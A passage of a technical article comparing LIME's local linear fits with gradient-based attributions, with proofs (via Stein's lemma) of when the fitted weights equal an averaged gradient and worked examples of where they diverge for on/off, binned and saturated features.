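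Differentiating the log-odds instead of the probability often avoids near-zero gradients on confident predictions. In the earlier three-word review, the gradient of the log-odds gives the exact effect of removing "superb", whereas the LIME weight on the probability greatly overstated it. The example favours the gradient because the log-odds are perfectly linear. LIME would find the same weights if it were fitted to the log-odds, so the advantage comes from choosing a better output to explain.

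According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, the library's LIME for language models explains the log-probability by default. When an answer is almost certain, its log-probability is nearly as flat as its probability, so taking the gradient of the log-probability instead would help very little.

### Questions about removal

Some questions are about a specific change, such as what the model would predict if Dave lived in Seattle instead of Palm Coast. No city's embedding lies a tiny step from Palm Coast's in the direction of Seattle's. In the Captum tutorial, using "Palm Coast" rather than "Seattle" made "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two cities' embeddings gives an estimate of this effect, but the estimate is good only if the output changes almost linearly between them.

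The tutorial also describes a case in which this estimate fails. Suppose a model predicts golf if someone is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. With x₁ and x₂ standing for the two facts, a smooth version of the rule is

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

For Dave both facts are true, so the output is 1. Removing either fact leaves it at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Both partial derivatives are 0, so the grouped gradient would give neither fact any importance. An equally weighted linear fit on all four combinations gives each fact a weight of ½, because it includes cases where the other fact is already missing. The tutorial recommends LIME and related methods for this reason. However, integrated gradients starting from (0, 0) also give ½ to each, so the example is an argument only against relying on the gradient at one point.

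### Comparing different kinds of model

Models are easier to compare when one method can explain all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a company can replace its model without teaching users to read a new kind of explanation. They compare two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "This is not bad." One is a logistic regression on single words, and the other is an LSTM, a neural network that processes text in order. For the LSTM, LIME gave both "not" and "bad" positive weights, because the model's positive prediction depended on the two words together.

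Both of these classifiers are differentiable, so a grouped gradient could have compared them too. The argument for LIME is much stronger when one of the models is a random forest, which has no useful gradient. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 32 datasets with models that included logistic regression and random forests, so a gradient method would not have worked for every model. They chose LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time, because these methods are widely used and work on any model, and because they wanted to be able to add neural networks later.

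Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, had less need of LIME. They trained three neural networks to detect lung cancer in CT scans: a small convolutional network, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. They explained all three with LIME, using 1,000 variations and the same image regions each time, and said they used only one method to make comparison easy. The networks' predictions correlated at about 0.99 or higher, but their LIME explanations correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. Poudel and Veksler concluded that the networks reached the same diagnoses by different visual reasoning.

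Since they had trained all three networks themselves, they could easily have added up gradients over the same regions as a useful check. They do not report how well two LIME runs on the same network agree, so random sampling may account for some of the disagreement between networks.

### Choosing LIME when both methods are available

Current software makes it easy to choose either method. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists gradient methods for any differentiable model and perturbation methods, which alter the input and observe the output, for "any traditional or neural network model". But for language models, both of the library's classes need a model that the user has loaded directly, so anyone who runs LIME through them has access to the weights and normally to the gradient. The gradient class also scores each input token's influence on each token of the answer, while LIME gives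 one set of scores for the whole answer.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used LIME and SHAP on two open Llama models to test whether the input words that influence a model's answer also influence the explanation it then writes for that answer. They describe SHAP as rigorous but slow, and LIME as giving up some precision for efficiency. That is a reason to choose LIME over SHAP, but not over a gradient. They also ran integrated gradients on the embeddings.

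Admoni and colleagues trained models so that their answers and explanations would depend on more similar words. The improvement carried over to new subject areas, but not from one method of scoring words to the other. They concluded that the two methods capture different notions of relevance. Someone who uses LIME out of habit may therefore get a different explanation than a gradient would have given, even when the model allows both.

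## Proofs that, for continuous inputs, the fit equals an average gradient

LIME's on/off features remove parts of the instance completely. A local linear fit can instead use variations that shift every raw feature by a small random amount. With enough of these variations, the fitted weights equal the average of the gradients at those points. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* for a simplified LIME that they call Continuous LIME (C-LIME).

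### The weights of a plane fitted to noisy copies

C-LIME creates each variation a by adding Gaussian noise to the instance x. In the usual version, the noise is independent across features and has the same standard deviation s in each, which is the width of the neighbourhood. C-LIME then fits a plane to the model's outputs by ordinary least squares. It uses no on/off features, closeness weights or limit on the number of nonzero weights.

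With an unlimited supply of variations, the fit minimises

E[ (f(a) − b − w·(a − x))² ]

where E means the average over all variations, b is the plane's height at the instance, and w is the list of weights. The minimum is where the derivatives with respect to b and w are both zero. The derivative with respect to b gives b = E[f(a)], so the plane passes through the average output of the variations and not through the model's output at the instance. The derivative with respect to w gives

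V w = cov(a, f(a)), so w = V⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

Here cov(a, f(a)) is the vector of covariances between each feature and the output. V is the covariance matrix of the noise, with the variance of each feature's noise on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere if the noise is independent across features. In the usual version, the weight of feature i is therefore cov(aᵢ, f(a))/s², the ordinary regression slope of the output on that feature.

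Leaving out LIME's closeness weights loses very little. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that giving more weight to close variations is equivalent to drawing more of them close to the instance. If the noise has width s and a variation at distance D has LIME's original weight, exp(−D²/σ²), the combined effect is Gaussian noise with a smaller width s′:

1/s′² = 1/s² + 2/σ²

For example, if s and σ are both 1, the fit behaves like an unweighted one with width 0.58.

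The same reasoning applies to the LIME package when every column of a table is numeric and the user has turned off binning and chosen to sample around the instance. The package then adds noise of one standard deviation to each column. With ten columns, its default closeness weights reduce the effective width only to 0.92 standard deviations, so the nominally local fit covers variations spread almost as widely as the data.

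### Stein's lemma turns the slope into an average gradient

The formula for w uses only the model's outputs. Stein's lemma, which the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981, connects it to the gradient. The proof for one feature is short. The bell curve p(a), centred on x with standard deviation s, has the derivative

p′(a) = −((a − x)/s²) · p(a)

This makes it possible to replace (a − x)/s² inside the covariance and then integrate by parts:

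cov(a, f(a))/s² = ∫ f(a) · ((a − x)/s²) · p(a) da = −∫ f(a) · p′(a) da = ∫ f′(a) · p(a) da = E[f′(a)]

Integration by parts normally leaves a term for the two ends of the range, but here it disappears, because the bell curve falls to zero faster than any ordinary model's output grows. Repeating the argument for every feature gives

w = V⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)) = E[∇f(a)]

where ∇f(a) is the gradient at a. The right-hand side is the averaged gradient that Smilkov and colleagues proposed as SmoothGrad. Agarwal and colleagues prove the result for any invertible V, so it also covers correlated noise. They checked it on small neural networks, where the two explanations drew closer together as the number of variations grew.

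The fitted slope equals the plain average of the gradients in general only if the noise is Gaussian. If the noise in a single feature is instead uniform between −r and r, the same integration by parts shows that the slope is still a weighted average of gradients, but the weight for a shift of u is proportional to r² − u², so gradients near the instance count more than those near the edges. For f(x) = x³ at 0 with r = 1, the fitted slope is 0.6, while the plain average of the gradients is 1.

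As the width s shrinks towards zero, the variations concentrate around the instance. If the gradient is continuous there, the average gradient tends to the gradient at the instance. The fit then has the same weights as the tangent plane, so sampling adds no information beyond the gradient. At a kink, the function has no single gradient for the average to approach. For example, the ReLU, max(0, x), has slope 0 to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right, and the fitted slope at 0 is ½ for every width.

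### How the width changes the weights

In simple cases, the averaged gradient has an exact formula:

- For x³, it is 3x² + 3s², while the gradient is 3x².
- For sin(wx), where w is now the frequency of the wave, it is w·cos(wx)·exp(−w²s²/2), while the gradient is w·cos(wx).
- For max(0, x), it is the probability that a variation is above zero, while the gradient is 0 or 1.

The table compares the gradient with the fitted slope at two widths, and adds x² for comparison.

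| Function and point | Gradient | Fit, s = 0.1 | Fit, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² at 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x³ at 1 | 3 | 3.03 | 6 |
| sin(5x) at 0 | 5 | 4.41 | 0.00002 |
| max(0, x) at −0.5 | 0 | 0.0000003 | 0.31 |

The first row shows that curvature does not by itself separate the fit from the gradient. The slope of x² is steeper on one side of the instance by exactly as much as it is shallower on the other, so the average is unchanged. A gap appears when the curvature itself changes. For a smooth function of one feature and a small width,

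fitted slope − gradient ≈ (s²/2) · f‴(x)

where f‴ is the third derivative. Halving the width therefore cuts the gap to about a quarter. For x³ the third derivative is 6, so the formula gives 3s², which is exact.

The product x₁x₂ from the first section behaves like x². At (1, 1) its gradient is (1, 1), and a Gaussian fit of any width also gives each feature a weight of 1. Sampling and fitting are therefore not enough to make a surrogate differ from the gradient, even when the features interact. A fit on the four on/off inputs, by contrast, would give each feature a weight of ½.

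With the sine wave, the gap between the gradient and the fitted slope depends on the width relative to the length of a ripple. Take f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(50x), which rises steadily apart from small, fast ripples. At x = 0.063 the gradient is −4, because the point is on the downward side of a ripple, but the fitted slope at width 0.1 is 1.00. The gradient would mislead a reader who wants to know whether larger values of x tend to raise the output. Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging gradients because of sharp changes like these.

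For max(0, x) at −0.5, every derivative is zero, so the derivatives there can't show that the slope changes half a unit away. The fitted slope depends on how many widths away the kink is. At width 1, about 31% of the variations fall beyond the kink, where the slope is 1, so the fitted slope is about 0.31. A network made of linear layers and ReLUs also consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, but in many dimensions. Its fitted weights are the average of the pieces' gradients, each weighted by the share of variations that land on that piece. The plain gradient is a good substitute for the fit when nearly all the variations stay on the instance's own piece.

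Averaging also reduces saturation. The first section's classifier, which applies the logistic function to 4x₁ + 2x₂, has a gradient of only (0.0099, 0.0049) at (1, 1). With independent noise of width 1, the averaged gradient is (0.152, 0.076), which is about 15 times larger, but the first weight is still twice the second. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when the output depends on the features only through a weighted sum, both explanations are proportional to the weights in that sum, whatever the noise width. For a logistic regression, the fit can therefore change the size of the scores but not their order.

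A wider neighbourhood also makes the explanation change more slowly from one instance to the next. Agarwal and colleagues state that if no gradient of the model is longer than M, the averaged gradient changes by at most M/(2s) per unit of distance between instances. That limit is too small, because the function |x| has gradients of length 1 and its averaged gradient changes at a rate of 0.80/s at 0. The proof loses a factor of two in converting between two definitions of the distance between distributions, but a limit of M/s holds. The plain gradient has no such limit and can reverse abruptly at a kink.

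### Eight methods as versions of one fit

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) treats the gradient and the local linear fit as solutions to the same problem. It describes eight common methods as linear approximations of the model that differ only in the neighbourhood and in the loss, which measures how far the linear function is from the model. One loss is the squared error between the two functions' outputs, and the other, gradient matching, is the squared distance between their gradients.

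| Method | Variations of the instance | What the linear function must match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Outputs |
| Averaged gradient (SmoothGrad) | Gaussian noise added | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise added, width tending to 0 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | All features multiplied by one random number between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The same, with the number tending to 1 | Gradients |
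| LIME | Random features set to zero, with closeness weights | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to zero, with different weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Falls in output |

The proof for the averaged gradient takes one step. A linear function's gradient is the same everywhere and equals its list of weights w, and the w with the smallest average squared distance to a set of gradients is their mean. This holds exactly for any finite set of variations, while the fit to outputs reaches the same answer only as the number of variations grows. For integrated gradients, Han and colleagues differentiate with respect to the multipliers. By the chain rule, this multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value, which explains the "times input" in these methods.

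In their account, the plain gradient and C-LIME differ mainly in the width of the neighbourhood they use, because the choice of loss stops mattering as the number of samples grows if the noise is Gaussian and the model is smooth. LIME differs more, because its neighbourhood contains only inputs with features removed. Their definition also requires the model and the explanation to take the same inputs, and they note that LIME breaks this rule when it uses on/off features to explain a model with continuous inputs.

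Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. If a linear explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood of a non-linear model, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error that any linear function could achieve over all inputs. For x² between −1 and 1, even the best straight line is off by ½ somewhere, so every local linear explanation of x² must be off by at least ½ in some neighbourhood.

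This supports their advice to choose a neighbourhood before choosing a method, but it is weak evidence about neighbourhoods of ordinary size. The proof takes the input where the explanation does worst, however far away it is, and uses the straight line from the instance to that input as the second neighbourhood. The theorem therefore does not show whether two moderate widths around the same instance would give noticeably different explanations. In the worked cases above, that depends on the model.

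Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by checking whether each method's explanation of a linear model returns the model's own weights. The plain gradient, the averaged gradient and C-LIME do this for continuous inputs. LIME, integrated gradients and gradient times input instead return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For continuous data, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the methods that add noise. But the weight times the value is the right answer when the question is how much removing a feature changes the output, so the test favours methods that answer a different question.

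### What sparsity adds

C-LIME has no limit on the number of nonzero weights, so the equality leaves open whether choosing K features by fitting is better than shortening a gradient. For independent noise of equal width, it isn't. Let m be the averaged gradient. The part of the output that the best plane leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with every feature, so the expected loss of any other set of weights w splits into two parts:

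expected loss = constant + s² · [ (w₁ − m₁)² + (w₂ − m₂)² + … ]

Setting a weight to zero adds s²mᵢ² to the loss and doesn't change the best value of any other weight. The best fit with K features therefore keeps the K entries of m with the largest absolute values, unchanged. If m is (0.9, −0.7, 0.2, 0.05) and K is 2, the best sparse fit is (0.9, −0.7, 0, 0). Sorting the entries of the averaged gradient by absolute value and keeping the top K gives the same result without a regression.

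Selecting features with the Lasso and then refitting, as LIME does, also gives this result. The Lasso adds features in order of the absolute value of their entries in m, and the second fit restores the weights that the Lasso shrank. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) notes that the same holds for regression in general. When the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, selecting with the Lasso and then fitting by least squares keeps every coefficient above a threshold, as an exhaustive search for the best subset does.

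A ridge penalty produces no sparsity here. Agarwal and colleagues derive the weights with a penalty λ, which, for independent noise of equal width s, multiplies every entry of m by s²/(s² + λ). With s = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, all the weights are halved. If λ stays fixed while s shrinks, the weights tend to zero, so λ must shrink too for them to approach the gradient.

If the noise is independent but has a different width sᵢ in each feature, dropping feature i raises the expected squared error by sᵢ²mᵢ², so the best sparse fit keeps the features with the largest sᵢ|mᵢ|. This matters for tables with mixed units. Suppose the averaged gradient of a loan score is 0.00001 per pound of income and 0.005 per year of age, and the noise has widths of £10,000 and ten years. The products are 0.1 and 0.05, so a fit with one feature would keep income, although its derivative is 500 times smaller. The entries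 of a gradient must therefore be multiplied by the same widths before they are ranked.

Correlated noise changes the result. Someone might use it to keep the variations realistic, for example by making height and weight rise together. The expected loss becomes

constant + (w − m)ᵀ V (w − m)

and the errors in different weights now interact. Take f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂, whose gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, and let the noise in both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Keeping the larger entry of the gradient gives a weight of 2 for x₁. The best fit using only x₁ gives it a weight of 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, because x₂ usually rises with x₁ and cancels part of its effect. The mean squared error is 0.19 with the weight of 1.1 and 1 with the weight of 2.

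The gradient gives the weight 2, which describes the effect of changing x₁ alone. Predicting the output from x₁ while the two features move together requires the weight 1.1, which can't be computed from the gradient without the covariances.

With three features, correlation can change which one the fit selects. Suppose m is (1, 0.9, 0.9), every variance is 1, and only the noise in the second and third features is correlated, at 0.8. The best single feature is then either the second or the third, with a weight of 1.62, because that weight also captures part of the other feature's effect. Keeping the largest entry of m would select the first feature and more than double the error.

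Han and colleagues suggest another way to get a short list, called SparseSmoothGrad, which adds a penalty for each nonzero weight to the gradient-matching loss. For a linear explanation, this problem has a closed-form solution, although they say it has none. The gradient-matching loss is a constant plus the squared distance between w and m, even when the noise is correlated, so the solution keeps every entry of m whose square is greater than the penalty and sets the rest to zero.

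The same results apply to image regions if each region has a continuous variable that is 1 for the original region and 0 for its replacement. If the variations add Gaussian noise to these variables, a region's fitted weight equals the average derivative of the output with respect to its variable, by Stein's lemma. By the chain rule, the derivative at the instance is gradient times input summed over the region's pixels, which is the grouped gradient from the previous section. The equality between fitted weight and average derivative does not hold when each variable can take only two values.

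### Where the equality fails

The theorem in Agarwal and colleagues' paper isn't true for functions with jumps, although they state it for any function. For example, the step function is 0 up to x = 0 and 1 above it. As with a decision tree, the averaged gradient is zero but the fitted slope isn't. The slope equals the height of the noise's bell curve at the jump, which is 0.397 for an instance at 0.1 and a width of 1.

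The mistake is in the conditions they give for Stein's lemma, which require only that the derivative exist almost everywhere and have a finite average. The step function meets both conditions. The version in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* requires the function to be absolutely continuous, which means that integrating its derivative between any two points gives the change in the function. The step function is not absolutely continuous, because its derivative integrates to 0 while the function rises by 1.

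*Stein estimation of the intensity of a spatial homogeneous Poisson point process* (2014) describes what is missing. At a jump, the derivative in the generalised sense includes a Dirac mass, an infinitely narrow spike whose area is the height of the jump. An ordinary gradient omits these spikes. For a function of one feature with separate jumps, the corrected equality is

fitted slope = E[f′(a)] + sum over jumps of (height of the jump × density of the noise at the jump)

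The gradient-matching loss has the same weakness. Han and colleagues argue that if this loss is zero, the explanation equals the model up to a constant. But for the step function, a flat line has zero loss and differs from the model by more than a constant.

As the width shrinks, the fitted slope for the step function can move away from the gradient before approaching it. At the input 0.1, the slope rises from 0.397 at width 1 to 2.42 at width 0.1, then falls to 0.00007 at width 0.02. It is largest when the width equals the distance to the jump. Someone who narrows the neighbourhood to get a more local answer could therefore see a feature's weight increase sixfold before it falls almost to zero.

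The theorem covers most neural networks, since linear layers, ReLUs, sigmoids and the softmax have no jumps. It doesn't cover decision trees, random forests or classifiers that return only a label. It also excludes networks that send each input to only a few of their parts, as many mixture-of-experts language models do, because the output can jump when the choice of parts changes.

When the theorem holds, fitting and averaging gradients estimate the same quantity, but the fit needs far fewer variations if the model has sudden, steep changes. For example, if the logistic function of 1000x replaces the step, the average gradient at 0.1 is 0.397, as the theorem requires, but nearly all of it comes from the rare variations that land very close to 0. With 1,000 variations at width 1, the average of the gradients has a standard error of about 0.26, compared with 0.01 for the fitted slope. For x²,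 averaging gradients is more precise, with a standard error of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for the fit.

### How much error any plane must leave

Even when the fitted weights equal the gradient, both can describe the model badly. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, give a lower limit on the error of any linear fit. If the model is twice differentiable and curved at the instance, then in a small neighbourhood of radius r

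root-mean-square error ≥ c · r² · ‖H‖

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, ‖H‖ measures its size, and c is a positive constant. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos label the result informal and give no value for c. For one feature with variations spread evenly between −r and r, c works out at about 0.15. The constant depends on how the variations are distributed, and it can be zero. If the model is curved only in x₁ and the noise changes only x₂, a plane fits perfectly.

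They use the limit to argue for replacing the plane with a neural decision tree, whose yes-or-no splits are smoothed so that it can bend. The limit gives no reason to prefer a fitted plane to the gradient, because it applies equally to the tangent plane. For x² with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the best plane has a root-mean-square error of 1.41s², compared with 1.73s² for the tangent plane. The two have the same slope, and the fitted plane has a smaller error only because it is s² higher.

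As Bouyahia and Kalogeratos stress, the error stays above zero however small the neighbourhood is. But it shrinks with the square of the width, while the change in output that the plane has to explain usually shrinks only in proportion to the width. For x² at 1, the best plane's R-squared is 0.67 at width 1 and 0.995 at width 0.1. At 0, where the slope of x² is zero, R-squared is 0 at every width because there is no linear trend to capture. The fitted slope equals the gradient exactly in all of these cases, so a low R-squared is a reason to doubt both explanations, but it is not evidence that they differ.

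## Proofs that on/off and binned features make the fit and the gradient differ

A fitted weight equals an average gradient when the variations shift each feature by a small continuous amount. LIME normally makes larger changes by deleting words, replacing image regions or moving a number into another range. Its weights still converge to fixed values as the number of variations grows, and these values have exact formulas. They come close to gradient times input for linear models, but can be far from any gradient taken at the instance for other models.

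### Linear models on images and text

Suppose an image model multiplies each pixel value x_u by a coefficient λ_u and adds up the results. Switching region j on changes each of its pixels from the replacement value b_u to x_u. In terms of the on/off features z_j, the output is

f = constant + Σ over regions j of z_j · [ Σ over pixels u in j of λ_u·(x_u − b_u) ]

This is already linear in the on/off features, so a linear fit reproduces it without error, and the weight of region j is

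w_j = Σ over pixels u in j of λ_u·(x_u − b_u)

Garreau and Mardaoui prove this and note that the formula does not include the width. The width only changes how much each variation counts in the fit, which makes no difference if the fit is perfect on all of them. Since λ_u is the partial derivative for pixel u, the weight is gradient times input, grouped by region. The plain gradient lacks the factor x_u − b_u. In their test on a handwritten digit, one region had large coefficients but only black pixels. Because the replacement colour was also black, LIME gave that region a weight of zero.

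By default, the package replaces each region with its own average colour. If a model adds up the brightness of a region, this replacement leaves the total unchanged, so the formula gives the region zero weight even if it contributes most of the output. Under this default, the weights for a linear model depend only on how its coefficients covary with pixel brightness inside each region.

For text, the result includes an extra factor. Many text classifiers use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. The usual version rescales the values so that their squares add up to 1. Deleting some words therefore raises the values of the words that remain. For a linear model on these values, a very wide neighbourhood and a long text that no single word dominates, Mardaoui and Garreau obtain

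w_j ≈ 1.36 · λ_j · (TF-IDF value of word j)

The factor 1.36 is 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15. Here 1.22 estimates how much a word's value rises on average in variations that keep it, and 1.15 is the same estimate for variations that also keep a second given word. Both come from putting the average share of deleted words, 1/3 and 1/4 respectively, into the formula 1/√(1 − share). Averaging the formula's values over the variations gives 4/3 and 6/5 instead, so the factor for a very wide neighbourhood should be 1.6. At the default width of 0.25, the same calculation gives about 1.31, which probably explains why 1.36 matched the experiments so well, since they used that width.

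The factor is the same for every word, so LIME and gradient times input should rank the words of such a model in the same order. The formula leaves out small contributions to each word's weight from all the other words. These usually cancel, but they add up if most coefficients have the same sign. If all coefficients and TF-IDF values are equal and the neighbourhood is very wide, they halve every weight.

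Multiplying the gradient by the input also affects the signs of the scores. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas for LIME and gradient explanations of a classifier with one attention layer. In their sentiment analysis example, every method marked the word "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input gave it a negative score, meaning that it counted against a positive classification. The mean of the word's gradient did not, and the gradient's length could not, because a length is never negative.

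### A difference between average outputs

For a model that is not linear, the weights depend on the width of the neighbourhood. In a very wide neighbourhood, the weight of an image region is the average output with the region on minus the average with it off, as it was for the words of the three-word review. Each variation with the region on can be paired with one that differs only in having it off, so the weight is the average effect of adding the region over every combination of the other regions. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) call this average the Banzhaf value in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* and compare it with other ways of summarising removals. For a picture with 72 regions, the average covers 2⁷¹ combinations, whereas the gradient describes the model only at the intact picture.

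The same rule holds for binned tables, where a feature is "on" if its value falls in the same bin as the instance's value. For text, where nearly intact and nearly empty variations are more common, a word gets a high weight if the average output with that word present is higher than the typical average for other words.

### Saturation and the choice of output

In the three-word review, the model's probability is sigmoid(−2 + 4a + 4b), where a and b indicate whether "superb" and "moving" are present. The table compares four measures for "superb" on two output scales.

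| Measure for "superb" | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full review | 0.0099 | 4 |
| Effect of deleting the word from the full review | 0.117 | 4 |
| Fit, default width | 0.266 | 4 |
| Fit, all variations equal | 0.439 | 4 |

On the probability scale, the equally weighted fit is 44 times the gradient. The chain rule shows where the gap comes from. If p is the probability and s the log-odds, then

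∂p/∂a = p(1 − p) · ∂s/∂a

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.0025 for this review, so the gradient of a confident prediction is small for every feature. This saturation does not change the order of the features, because they all share the same factor. It affects the fit much less, because most of the fit's variations lack at least one of the two useful words and so fall on steeper parts of the curve.

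The log-odds are linear in the on/off features, so the two methods agree at every width. Someone who needs probabilities can convert the log-odds afterwards. For example, deleting "superb" lowers the log-odds from 6 to 2, which gives a probability of 0.881, exactly the model's output.

The choice of scale can also change the ratio between the features' weights. For the earlier classifier with the score 4x₁ + 2x₂, the equally weighted fit to the probability gives weights of 0.30 and 0.20, so the first feature seems to matter 1.5 times as much as the second. On the log-odds scale, the fit and the gradient both make it twice as important.

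Changing the scale removes the disagreement completely only if all the non-linearity is in the final step. Suppose the log-odds are instead −2 + 4·min(1, a + b), so either word alone has the full effect. At the complete review the log-odds are flat, so the gradient is zero for both words. The equally weighted fit gives each word a coefficient of 2.

### Outputs that need several features at once

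For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient is 1 for each feature, while the equally weighted fit gives each a coefficient of ½. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the gradient gives the exact effect of removing one feature, and the fit underestimates it by half.

In the earlier rule about the lawyer from Palm Coast, either feature is sufficient. An equally weighted fit gives this rule the same weights as the product, which needs both features. The two fits differ only in their constant, which is −¼ for the product and +¼ for the either-feature rule, and a chart of feature weights normally leaves the constant out. The gradient of the either-feature rule is 0, which is again correct for single removals, since removing one feature alone doesn't change the output. Here the gradient is more informative about the instance than the fit is.

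The gap between the fit and the gradient widens as more features must be present together. For a product of p on/off features, the image fit gives each one a weight of 1/2^(p−1), as it did for the shape detector. The text sampler more often produces variations with nearly all the words present, and for long texts Mardaoui and Garreau's results imply a weight of about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)). The table assumes that all variations count equally.

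| Features needed together | Gradient, and effect of removing one | LIME for images | LIME for text | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

For images, the number of features needed depends on the segmentation. Garreau and Mardaoui show that a shape inside one region gives that region a weight of 1. If even a few of the shape's pixels spill over into a neighbouring region, both regions get about ½. Dividing a picture more finely can therefore make an important object look unimportant, although the model has not changed. (Their detector uses hard thresholds, so its own pixel gradient is zero. The gradient column applies to a smooth product.)

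### Why integrated gradients come closer

Garreau and Mardaoui considered approximating LIME on a neural network by replacing the network with its tangent plane at the original picture and applying the formula for linear models, which gives the grouped gradient. They rejected this for two reasons. First, LIME's variations lie between the original picture and a fully replaced one, and a network is rarely linear over that distance. Second, the gradient at either end can be close to zero because of saturation. They illustrated both problems by plotting the output of InceptionV3, an image classifier, along the straight line between the two pictures.

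They therefore used the average gradient along that line. If g_u is the average partial derivative for pixel u, the approximation is

f(x) ≈ f(b) + Σ over pixels u of g_u·(x_u − b_u)

Applying the linear formula to this approximation gives

w_j ≈ Σ over pixels u in j of g_u·(x_u − b_u)

Each term is the integrated gradient of one pixel, so the prediction for LIME's weight is the sum of integrated gradients over the region.

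A quadratic model shows why this works better than the plain gradient. Let each region have a fade level z_j between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (original), and suppose the output is

F(z) = Σ a_j·z_j + Σ over pairs of b_jk·z_j·z_k

At the original picture, the derivative for region 1 is a₁ plus the sum of its pair terms b₁ₖ. In the equally weighted fit, the weight is a₁ plus half that sum, because every other region is present only half the time. Integrated gradients also give a₁ plus half the sum, because the fade level along the line averages ½. Summed integrated gradients still match the wide image fit exactly when the model has squared terms, so they match for any quadratic model, while the plain gradient gives the pair terms twice the weight they have in the fit.

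The match becomes approximate when three or more regions interact, as in the table above. A single gradient taken at the half-faded picture, where every z_j is ½, would also reproduce the fit for quadratic models and for products of any number of different regions. But a real network may respond differently to an evenly faded picture than to one with half of its regions missing. Garreau and Mardaoui measured a smaller overlap for more complex networks. For a random forest, integrated gradients are zero, so they are unrelated to the fit.

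Integrated gradients always add up to the change in output between the replaced and the original input, but LIME's weights sometimes do not. *GRALIS* (2026), which places several explanation methods in one mathematical framework, states that LIME's weights add up to this change only when the fit has no error. That condition is too strict, because in the three-word review the equally weighted fit misses every output by 0.16, yet its weights sum to 0.878, exactly the difference between the full and the empty review. The sum is also correct for every quadratic model, but for a product of three features it is 0.75 instead of 1.

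### Binned features in tables

On tabular data, the fitted weights and the gradient can differ even when the model is linear. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) tested f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ on data with ten features, using a version of LIME that divides each feature into four ranges and weights variations by their actual distance from the instance. The gradient is 10 for x₁ and −10 for x₂, but the fitted weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. The eight unused features got weights near zero.

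The fit only records whether a value lies in the instance's range, so it cannot reproduce even a straight line without error. In their formula, the weight works out as

w_j = slope_j × (average of feature j inside the instance's range − average outside it)

where both averages give more weight to variations close to the instance. The gap between the averages was therefore 1.14 for x₁ and 0.41 for x₂. It depends on where the instance and its range lie relative to the rest of the data, and not on the model.

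When Garreau and von Luxburg lowered the width from 1 to 0.53, the weight of x₂ vanished, although the model still used x₂ as much as x₁. A single feature is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose its values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the ranges meet at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, and the instance lies at 0.43. For a linear model with a slope of 10, the formula gives these weights:

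| Width | Fitted weight |
|---|---|
| Very wide | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Approaching 0 | −2.4 |

In a wide neighbourhood, the values outside the range lie on both sides of it and average −0.11, while those inside average 0.32. In a narrow neighbourhood, the outside values that count most lie just above 0.67, the nearest edge. The outside average is then higher than the inside average, so the weight is negative even though the slope is positive. The two averages are equal at a width of about 0.53. There is such a width whenever the middle of the range lies between the instance and the mean of the data.

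The LIME package avoids this particular problem because it weights a variation by the number of ranges it shares with the instance. In their later analysis of the package, Garreau and von Luxburg show that for linear models this leads to

w_j = slope_j × (mean in the instance's range − average of the means in the other ranges)

The weight no longer depends on the width, but the number of ranges can still make it zero. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the instance lies just above 0. With four ranges, the mean in the instance's range is 2.5 and the other three means average −0.83, so the weight is 3.33 times the slope. With five ranges, the instance falls in the middle one, whose mean is 0, and the other means also average 0, so the weight is zero whatever the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this in a ten-feature model, where changing from four ranges to five brought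 all the weights close to zero.

The sign can also change between almost identical instances. With four ranges, an instance just below 0 would have a weight of −3.33 times the slope. This is correct as a comparison of ranges, because a value between −5 and 0 is lower than the average of the alternatives. But a reader who takes the sign as the direction in which the feature pushes the prediction would be wrong for one of the two instances, whereas the gradient gives the right direction for both. For a linear model, multiplying each partial derivative by the same difference in means also gives the package's weights without sampling.

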